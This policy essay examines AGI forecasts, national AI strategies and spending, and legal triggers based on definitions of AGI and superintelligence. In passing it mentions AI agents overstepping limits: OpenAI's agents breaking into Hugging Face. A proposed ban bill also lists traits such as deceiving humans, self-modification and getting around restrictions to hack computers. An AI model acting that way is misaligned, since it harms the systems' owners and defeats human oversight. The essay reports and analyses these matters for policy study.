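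American intelligence agencies have said less in public about AGI. Their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, published on 18 March, identifies AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies (Wang, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, 2026). It also covers AI in combat and economic competition, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). These concerns apply whether or not AGI arrives. The Pentagon's steering committee, which must analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI, may give a fuller official view in its report, due in January 2027.

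Outside surveys of policy experts and officials have not produced an agreed date for AGI either. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published the views of 350 foreign policy experts on what AI would look like by 2035. They agreed on little except that governments were failing to keep up. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another survey, which asked current and former US officials about the danger that people will lose control of AI. That is a different question from when AGI will arrive, since people could lose control of a system that falls short of AGI or keep control of AGI itself.

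#### Why planners refuse to pick a year

The evidence does not support a single forecast of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues found that people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Some expect larger versions of current systems to be enough for AGI, while others think it needs a new approach. They also disagree about how quickly AI could improve itself and how quickly businesses would use it.

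A single date can also lead to a fragile plan. A retraining programme designed around AGI in 2035 would be too late if AGI arrived in 2029 and might have lost its funding if AGI arrived in 2045. Scenarios encourage officials to look for measures that would be useful in every case, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which goes ahead without agreement on how likely the crisis is. In *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, an earlier edition of the British work, GO-Science likewise calls scenarios a tool for finding a resilient course of action and says they "are not predictions".

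Forecasts can also influence events. Gordon Moore's prediction about how quickly computer chips would improve became a target for the industry, because each company expected its competitors to meet it. An official date for AGI could similarly attract investment or make a rival government hurry.

But scenarios without probabilities can leave an official with too little information to make a decision. Suppose a ministry could spend €1 billion on precautions that would prevent €20 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2030, and would otherwise achieve nothing. On average, the precautions are worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. The ministry can decide without predicting a date, as long as it knows whether the chance is above that threshold. A report that calls every scenario plausible doesn't provide that information. Planners could keep their scenarios and attach rough probability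 ranges, which they could revise each year.

The choice of 2030 is also starting to look late. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligence, which is well beyond most definitions of AGI, could arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research. They may be wrong, but a government that wants to prepare for that possibility needs scenarios for the next 12 months as well as the next four years.

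### Von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave a speech on the EU's next long-term budget (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). When the EU negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this "already next year".

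Von der Leyen used the forecast as an example in arguing for a more flexible EU budget. The EU had committed 90% of its budget in advance, and its flexible funds amounted to less than 4%. She wanted more money that the EU could redirect when circumstances changed, because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. Her argument was sensible and did not depend on a confident prediction about 2026.

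The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to ask what the prediction was based on. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually cited statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three lead companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress in AI.

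On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. It had 73 signatories at first (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025) and more than 200 a week later (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). The letter calls her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and describes the executives' remarks as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced by the blogger peberanek in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The signatories asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence instead.

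The Commission's answer was much more cautious than von der Leyen's speech in May, which scientists had protested. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios.

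#### Was she right?

The forecast year is almost over, and the forecast has proved more accurate than its evidence justified. AI has clearly approached human reasoning in some areas and overtaken it in others, as shown by the Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC Prize's games. The word "inaccurate" in the scientists' letter therefore seems less justified now.

Von der Leyen forecast that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and the Commission explicitly rejected the stricter reading that AI would reason as well as people in every respect. Epoch AI's tests on its own work showed that the stricter version has not come true.

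Her comparison with the past was also reasonable. Around 2020, when the EU was negotiating its current budget, Cotra's model gave a central estimate of about 2050, and the Metaculus forecast was even later.

The complaint about evidence remains valid even though the forecast did well. The three executives had reason to sound optimistic whether or not rapid progress was coming, so their statements alone were weak evidence that it was. The first International AI Safety Report, published nearly four months before the speech, offered better evidence. It would have supported a claim that AI was improving rapidly and that experts disagreed about what would come next, which was all the budget argument required.

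The Commission also weakened its case by using AI carelessly. According to RTÉ, the ICCL complained that at least one link in a Commission response to a document request had come from ChatGPT. The Commission replied that it had clear guidelines for its staff. The link makes it harder to believe that officials had checked the evidence carefully, though it does not affect whether the forecast was right.

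### What developers know and what they gain

Developers' recent forecasts are much earlier than those in the 2023 survey, though each uses a different definition. Sarma and colleagues quote Amodei's January 2026 prediction that AI would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in multiple fields within one to two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

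| Forecaster | Dates implied | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2027 to January 2028 | Match Nobel laureates in multiple fields |
| Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Legg | More likely than not by the end of 2027 | Do the kinds of mental task that people can typically do |

DeepMind founders Hassabis and Legg could easily both be right, because they differ mostly in how they define AGI. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Almost nobody alive could pass such a test, so a system could meet Legg's standard years before it met Hassabis's.

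Governments have good reasons to listen to developers, who see their models months before anyone else and can measure how much those models speed up their own research. The model that found the Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, was unreleased, so an outside forecaster who relied on public products would have underestimated what AI could do. Developers also back their forecasts with money. Sarma and colleagues cite plans by large technology firms to spend more than $300 billion in a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests that the companies' optimism is at least partly sincere.

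However, this spending is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies that spend most also make many of the boldest forecasts, and those forecasts help them raise money and recruit staff. A firm might also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is close.

Sincere insiders can also be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. But the programmers had nothing to sell and still misjudged how AI affected their own work. An executive who sincerely believes that AI is transforming a company's research could be similarly mistaken.

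Governments would also be mistaken to discard developers' forecasts because of the conflict of interest, as the von der Leyen episode shows. Instead of asking developers for dates, they would do better to ask them to measure how much of their AI research their systems complete unaided, how quickly that share is growing, and whether the research is advancing faster as a result. Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing such data with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium. Forecasters with no stake in the companies could then make their own estimates from the same evidence.

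Until developers provide those measurements, how far governments should rely on their predicted dates depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A security agency can reasonably prepare for AGI in 2027 without believing it will arrive then, since preparing too early wastes some money and preparing too late could be disastrous. A finance ministry that counted on tax revenue from AGI in 2027 would be taking a much bigger risk by relying on the same forecast.

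## How have claims about AGI shaped national strategy and spending?

Claims about AGI have changed what politicians say about AI more than what governments pay for. In 2024 an advisory body asked the US Congress for a crash programme to build AGI, but Congress has not publicly funded one. Governments have committed very large sums to chips, data centres and scientific computing, but mostly for reasons that would hold even if AGI were decades away. Supporters of the proposed American programme justified it as a race with China, although the Chinese phrase usually translated as "AGI" can also mean something much more ordinary.

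### The 2024 proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress in November 2024. The first, in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

USCC wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves money one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build something that only the government will use. USCC named no budget, and Reuters noted in its report on the launch that there was no specific investment strategy (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Michael Kuiken, a USCC commissioner, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United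 States to be the "first mover" on AGI. He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but that USCC had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

USCC also wanted Congress to direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". American law lets the government put certain orders ahead of others when national defence requires it, as GAO's *Defense Production Act* explains, and DX is the highest priority. Suppose a factory has promised all ten of the large transformers it can build this month to hospitals and housing developers. If the AGI programme places a DX-rated order for six that it needs this month, the factory must supply those six first, and some of the earlier customers have to wait.

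In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, published the same week, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote that a DX rating would put the government first in line for every advanced chip Nvidia sold, for chips already running in American data centres, and for AI companies' models and training data, though it would not let the government seize private property. Ball thought this priority came close to command-and-control powers over anything the programme needed, and that the bill could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

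The recommendation sets no limit on what the programme could need. USCC's definition of AGI, with its two conflicting standards, does little to narrow this, because nobody knows what equipment it takes to build a system that outperforms the best human minds at every task. An official could argue that the programme needs chips, power stations or much of the electrical industry. The recommendation also includes nothing on how the government would test such a system or keep it under control.

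### The evidence about China

USCC's evidence is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a long chapter of the same report that covers the main ingredients of AI one by one.

| Ingredient | Position in 2024, according to USCC |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese firms about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced processors |
| Cloud computing | Three American firms had 67% of the world market; the three largest Chinese firms had about 8% |
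| AI models | Chinese firms one to two years behind, by industry estimates |
| Data | Each country had some advantages |
| State support | More than $150 billion for Chinese chipmaking since 2014, and possibly $197.5 billion |

This is good evidence that China wanted a powerful AI industry and that the United States was ahead in most of what such an industry needs, but not that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, said when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI", but in the report's roughly 800 pages Ball could find the term only in the recommendation itself. The wording seemed to him to have been inserted, perhaps to test how the public would react.

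The chapter also contains some basic mistakes. It refers to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and says generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes do not affect the chip figures, which come from outside specialists, but they are worrying in a document that recommends wartime powers over the industry it describes.

USCC could reply that the best evidence about a rival's intentions is usually secret, and its members received classified briefings. Kuiken's first-mover argument also applies whether or not China is racing to build AGI. If AGI would give its first owner a lasting military advantage, the United States might want it first even if nobody else had started.

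But the claim about military advantage needs support, and Ball was not convinced. He asked whether AGI would be more like electricity than a bomb. Every modern army depends on electricity, but no one would have developed it through a Manhattan Project. He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, since China can build power plants and data centres quickly and could pool its chips in one place. He raised more practical questions too, such as whether the leading laboratories would have to merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could take part.

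Ball's doubt about very large data centres looks weaker now. He suspected they might not be worth building, because bigger models were bringing smaller improvements. Since then, according to Jensen Huang, OpenAI has used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-6 Astra, and the model is far better than anything available in 2024. This does not vindicate USCC, though, because private companies paid for those chips, and the main thing USCC wanted public money to achieve went ahead without a federal AGI programme.

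### What happened to the idea

A year later, the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) did not repeat the request for a public AGI programme. USCC instead proposed requiring Chinese customers to rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud, under supervision, rather than buy them. One recommendation on advanced technology is classified, so it could include an AGI proposal.

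The 2025 report proposes a crash programme for quantum computing rather than AGI. USCC asked Congress to set a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. It said it was presuming, for the purposes of the recommendation, that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and "likely concealing the location and status of its most advanced efforts". This presumption is not evidence, but readers can see it and decide whether to accept it, whereas the AGI proposal included no such disclosure.

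By 2026 the subject had changed again, this time to data. In August Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was USCC's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). He argued that China had found ways to combine and label data and supply it quickly to those who could use it. According to a USCC report published that month, China was also gathering business and industrial data that developers cannot collect from the open internet. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has chapters on data and on the chain of technologies from chips to finished models. A Chinese-language summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme. It lists security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses, and a rule that companies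 exporting advanced chips to China must show that the sales do not use up capacity Americans need.

Congress still wanted to beat China, and at a June 2026 hearing members of both parties supported keeping America's lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). Congress also took a much cheaper step on AGI by ordering the Pentagon to set up a steering committee, which has no budget of its own.

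The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI. The order compares the two in urgency and ambition, but the mission differs from USCC's programme because its purpose is to use AI to speed up science. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and research data in a single platform, train scientific models there, and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of these problems. Scientists could judge the mission's results, such as whether it had helped with nuclear fusion, without taking a position on AGI.

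### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* means

The argument about a race depends partly on translation. In Chinese, *rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "in general use". Chinese researchers use *tongyong rengong zhineng* for AGI in the English sense, but often also for what English calls general-purpose AI, which can do many jobs, in contrast to *zhuanyong*, or special-purpose, AI.

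In April 2023 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for China to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, build an environment for innovation and guard against the risks. The phrase can mean AGI, in which case China's leaders made human-level AI a national priority, or general-purpose AI, in which case they wanted Chinese companies to catch up with ChatGPT, released five months earlier. The timing makes the second reading somewhat more likely, though a leader could also have meant both or not have thought about the difference.

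The city of Beijing's policy is harder to classify because it seems to use *tongyong rengong zhineng* in two senses. In May 2023 the city issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, most of which concern computing power, training data and large language models. The measures encourage the use of the technology in government services, medicine, finance and city management. AGI does not exist yet, so the term must mean general-purpose AI here. But the measures also support research into robots with AI, general agents and brain-inspired systems as new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Companies were already selling general-purpose AI, so "AGI" is probably the better translation in this part.

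A translator who uses one English term for the whole document will therefore get part of it wrong. Using "AGI" throughout would suggest that Beijing plans to put human-level machines in its tax offices, while "general-purpose AI" would hide a real programme of long-term research.

The national AI Plus policy depends much less on this choice. Premier Li Qiang announced it in 2024 as a way to transform traditional industries with digital technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidance that set a goal of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure adoption, so China could meet them without improving on today's models, and building AGI in a laboratory would not be enough to meet them.

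### Is the Chinese state trying to build AGI?

Several facts suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city has supported since 2020, openly pursues it, and its director, Zhu Songchun, left a professorship in Los Angeles to run it. The founders of some leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, also say that AGI is their goal. The state is helping to pay for much of what they would need, including chips and data centres. The third phase of its main chip fund raised $47.5 billion in May 2024. USCC reports that by June 2024, a programme to build data centres in western China had attracted $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28.4 billion from other sources.

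The evidence against a Chinese national drive toward AGI is stronger. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan (2026) describes a Chinese effort to build up every layer of the technology, from chips to applications. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China is competing "on a different axis", focusing on putting AI to use, partly because it recognises its own constraints. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the choice to industry constraints and Beijing's policies.

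Xi Jinping's priorities fit this account. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for national mobilisation to make China self-reliant in AI hardware and software, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. That aim would make sense for a country that expected further American export controls, whether or not its leaders believed in AGI.

USCC's own staff have moved toward the same view. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) described a strategy in which most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. More users bring more improvements, which bring more users. Developers had already made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A joint report by House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) calls open models a deliberate strategy to make other countries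 dependent on China. Neither report describes a secret race to AGI, and a government that hoped to gain a decisive advantage from AGI would have good reason to stop its laboratories from giving their models away.

China's censorship rules are also weak evidence that its government is not in a desperate hurry to develop AGI. According to the USCC, developers must test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to show that the answers are politically safe, and must also submit thousands of questions that the models will refuse. A government in such a hurry might well have waived these requirements, but the Communist Party may simply care about censorship more than anything else.

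None of these analysts can observe the Chinese leadership's private discussions. They rely on many of the same speeches and policy documents, and two of the sources come from Brookings. They could all have missed a classified programme, although a large one would be hard to hide completely because it would need scarce chips, electricity and well-known researchers. Ball's essay quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could gather its chips into a single enormous data centre but had not done so. American intelligence agencies could watch for such a data centre, or for a sudden end to the publication of leading Chinese models.

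The dispute is often confused because people use "race" to mean several things. There is overwhelming public evidence that American and Chinese companies are competing to build the best models, and that the two governments are competing for economic and military advantage from AI. That evidence does not support the narrower claim that the Chinese state has an AGI programme that the United States must beat.

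Still, the difference may not last. China could change course quickly, because chips, power stations and trained engineers would be just as useful to an AGI programme as to AI Plus. A US Manhattan Project for AGI might even persuade China to start its own, which would make USCC's claim true.

### Who pays for AGI by name?

One way to separate spending on AGI from spending on AI is to ask whether the sponsor would still want the project if AGI were certain to be 50 years away. Sponsors would clearly still want most of the large programmes.

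| Programme | Public sum | Main purpose | Still worthwhile if AGI is 50 years away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCC's proposal | None named, none funded | Acquire AGI first | No |
| Genesis Mission | None fixed in the order | Faster scientific research | Yes |
| China's third chip fund | $47.5 billion, partly from state banks and companies | Domestic chip production | Yes |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund announced in 2025 | Computing power for European developers | Mostly |
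| South Korea's AGI research | About 1 trillion won planned | Core technology for AGI | Partly |

The sums cover different periods and mix public with other money, so they should not be added up or ranked. It would also be misleading to treat all public spending on AI as motivated by AGI. China's chip fund, for example, would make sense without any interest in AGI, because phones, cars and weapons all need chips.

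South Korea is unusual in naming AGI as what it wants to develop. In early 2025 its science ministry said it would seek about 1 trillion won, then roughly $700 million, for research on the underlying technology. That is a serious research budget but tiny beside what the leading American companies spend. It could hardly fund a race to build the largest model, but it could support work on abilities that larger models may not acquire by themselves, such as lasting memory. Much of that work would be useful even if AGI were never achieved. The Korean term, *beomyong ingong jineung*, has the same double meaning as the Chinese one, so people can disagree about what belongs in the programme.

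The European Union argues that it needs gigafactories because European companies and researchers have less computing power than their American rivals and depend heavily on foreign suppliers. In February 2025 it announced a plan for several of these very large data centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Ursula von der Leyen made her forecast about human reasoning three months later, and the case for the gigafactories does not depend on that forecast being right.

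A data centre is much easier to check than AGI because an auditor can count the chips, but those chips may sit idle. The USCC notes that China's western data centres have had trouble with demand, cost and the delay in sending data over long distances. European officials would do better to track how many hours the machines run, who uses them and what the users would otherwise have paid.

### What a funder needs from a definition

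A government that does want to pay for AGI needs a way to tell when it has been achieved. If Congress had accepted USCC's proposal in 2025, some official would now have to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had completed the programme. Greg Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" would suggest that it had. But USCC required a system to surpass the best human minds "at every task". GPT-6 Astra clearly does not meet that requirement, and no set of tests could prove that a later model did, so the programme would have no point at which it had to end.

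The contractors also could not be trusted to judge whether AGI had been achieved. A company due a bonus for delivering AGI would want to announce it early, while a company on an annual contract would benefit if AGI always seemed close but never arrived.

A more useful milestone would name one ability and a way to test it. Ledger, the hypothetical office-work system, does excellent work but retains nothing between assignments. A ministry could fund research on that weakness and require that, after 30 days of ordinary use, a system recall at least 90% of a set of facts it had been given only once, without access to the original files. People outside the project would choose the facts. The result would show whether the research had worked, though not whether the system was AGI. USCC's quantum proposal is better than its AGI proposal because it names three fields and a year, but it would still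 need a test for "computational advantage" in each field.

Milestones save the most money when later stages are expensive. Suppose a programme has three stages, costing $1 billion, $4 billion and $20 billion, and each has a 50% chance of success. The chance that all three succeed is one in eight. A government that commits to everything at the start spends $25 billion whatever happens. A government that stops at the first failure spends, on average:

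1 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.25 × 20) = $8 billion

Its chance of success is the same if the tests are accurate, but early tests of a new approach often aren't. A memory system might score close to zero for years before a small change makes it work, so a funder should probably give some failed projects a second attempt.

A government that justifies a programme as a race also needs a plan for what to do if it learns that there is no race. The Manhattan Project began largely because American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators captured documents showing that Germany was far from building a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat decided that he no longer had a reason to take part, and left. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

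## What happens when a legal rule or contract depends on a definition?

A definition in a law or contract acts as a trigger when a penalty, duty or payment depends on whether a particular system meets it. Bad wording in a funding milestone wastes money, but in a criminal law it can send someone to prison, and in a contract it can move billions of dollars from one company to another. Members of Congress have proposed a trigger based on superintelligence, and OpenAI and Microsoft had one based on AGI until April 2026. The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York use quantities that are easier to measure, such as training computation and company revenue.

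### How a trigger goes wrong

A definition can cover too much or too little. Some American rules for drones and self-driving cars in the early 2010s described the technology so poorly that legislators repealed them, according to work by the legal scholar Ryan Calo that the Institute for Law & AI cites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to place nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send a warhead along part of an orbit and bring it down before it had gone all the way round. That arguably complied with the treaty while defeating its purpose.

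These mistakes happen because a definition stands in for what lawmakers care about. The treaty's drafters were worried about warheads overhead, and they thought "in orbit" was a close enough substitute. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose substitute was wrong from the start or became wrong as the technology changed.

It also matters who applies the definition. A regulator can tell a company whether the definition applies before the company builds anything, while a jury decides after the fact. A contract may leave the decision to one of the parties, which may profit from the outcome.

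### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), AI would meet the bill's definition if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most fields, or if it is capable of planning and achieving humanity's destruction or disempowerment. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty".

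The sponsors' summary of 3 September had covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The bill drops "match", so it no longer bans AI that only equals people. But "most" still requires someone to count tasks. This is a much more serious problem here than in Senator Rounds's bill to create a committee, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

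The other half of the definition is hard to use for a different reason. No tester could safely find out whether a system could destroy humanity, even though few people would object to banning one that could.

#### The precursor traits

The bill also bans systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying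 its own functions.

Reason's main objection is that today's AI already has some of these traits. The sponsors themselves said in the press release announcing the bill that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with the research.

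A defence lawyer could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that current models are still poor at planning research. That argument might work for "automate", but it would not help much with "greatly accelerate", since doubling the rate of improvement is hard to dismiss as a small effect. The hacking trait is even clearer, because GPT-6.2 Astra reliably broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. Reason's objection therefore seems right for the leading models.

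If so, the bill's two main measures conflict. The bill would only temporarily pause work on advanced systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department. But a model with a precursor trait would already be permanently banned, so its developer could not resume work on it when the pause ended.

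The developer might be able to remove the trait, and under the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal is plausible for knowledge of pathogens but much harder for deception, because writing a convincing con artist in a novel takes a good deal of knowledge about how to deceive people.

Reason also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because possession is also banned, a person could face these penalties for downloading an open model and keeping it despite knowing that it might have one of the traits.

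#### The case for acting early

The sponsors argue that a law that waited for superintelligence would come too late. Sanders told reporters that if AI's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, and he compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders also mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in his first announcement. Casar says that leaving safety to companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors liken the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

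Some people in the industry agree. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

A ban has to be triggered by something that appears before a system escapes human control, because nobody could enforce it afterward. Such an early trigger will also catch some harmless systems. The need for one is a much better argument for stopping a developer for a review than for imprisoning someone who possesses a system whose traits "could lead to" something else.

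Several critics share at least part of the sponsors' concern. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and would consider a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and asked for "a more measured approach". The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects more broadly that a ban would slow medicine and science.

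The bill was always unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He would have to define that term too, because Reason found that the September bill uses it once and never defines it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that another bill, in Britain, would also ban superintelligence.

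### A bill that orders tests

A year earlier, Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a different use for a definition of superintelligence in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, reports that Hawley's definition combines superhuman cognitive performance with the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. The autonomy condition makes it narrower than the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill. A system that answered every question better than any expert, but acted only when prompted, would probably not qualify.

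Under Hawley's bill, a developer's main duty would be to take part in a federal testing programme. The duty would apply if training the system took more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the system met that definition, although the Secretary of Energy could propose a different test for Congress to approve. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, and that companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

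Hawley's testing arrangement can tolerate a vague definition of superintelligence. Poor wording might lead federal testers to look for the wrong signs for a while, but they could correct that as they learned more. In the Sanders and Casar bill, however, poor wording could put an engineer on trial.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the word "AGI". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. By declaring AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from a potentially very valuable product. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration.

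#### A profit test

In December 2024 TechCrunch relayed a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial definition of AGI. METR cites that article for the figure of $100 billion in profits. Profits are far easier to verify than a standard like "most economically valuable work". The test also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and could not have ended Microsoft's rights just by producing an impressive model.

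A profit test is flawed because profit depends on choices that have nothing to do with how capable a system is. A company could meet the test much sooner if it stopped trying to build AGI. Suppose OpenAI takes in $60 billion a year more than its running costs and spends $55 billion of that on research. Its profit is $5 billion a year, so it would need 20 years to accumulate $100 billion. If it cancelled the research, it would need 20 months.

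#### An expert panel

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Willison (2026), a programmer who has tracked the wording on his blog, quotes the terms. Microsoft would keep its rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft also depended on the panel's verdict.

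The panel stopped OpenAI from judging its own claim, but experts still need a standard. Two honest panels could reach opposite verdicts if only one thought AGI required lasting memory. The choice of members would also have mattered a great deal. For example, if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20% of it, each year's delay in the verdict would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

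#### The present terms

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause from their agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

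Just over four months later, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The remark did not affect either company's payments under the new terms. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have taken that claim to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest it.

Dates, such as 2032, and caps are good contract triggers because the parties cannot dispute whether they have been reached. They worked here because the companies mainly needed to divide money and rights. A safety law cannot rely on them because nobody knows when a dangerous ability will appear.

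### Training computation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to judge, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

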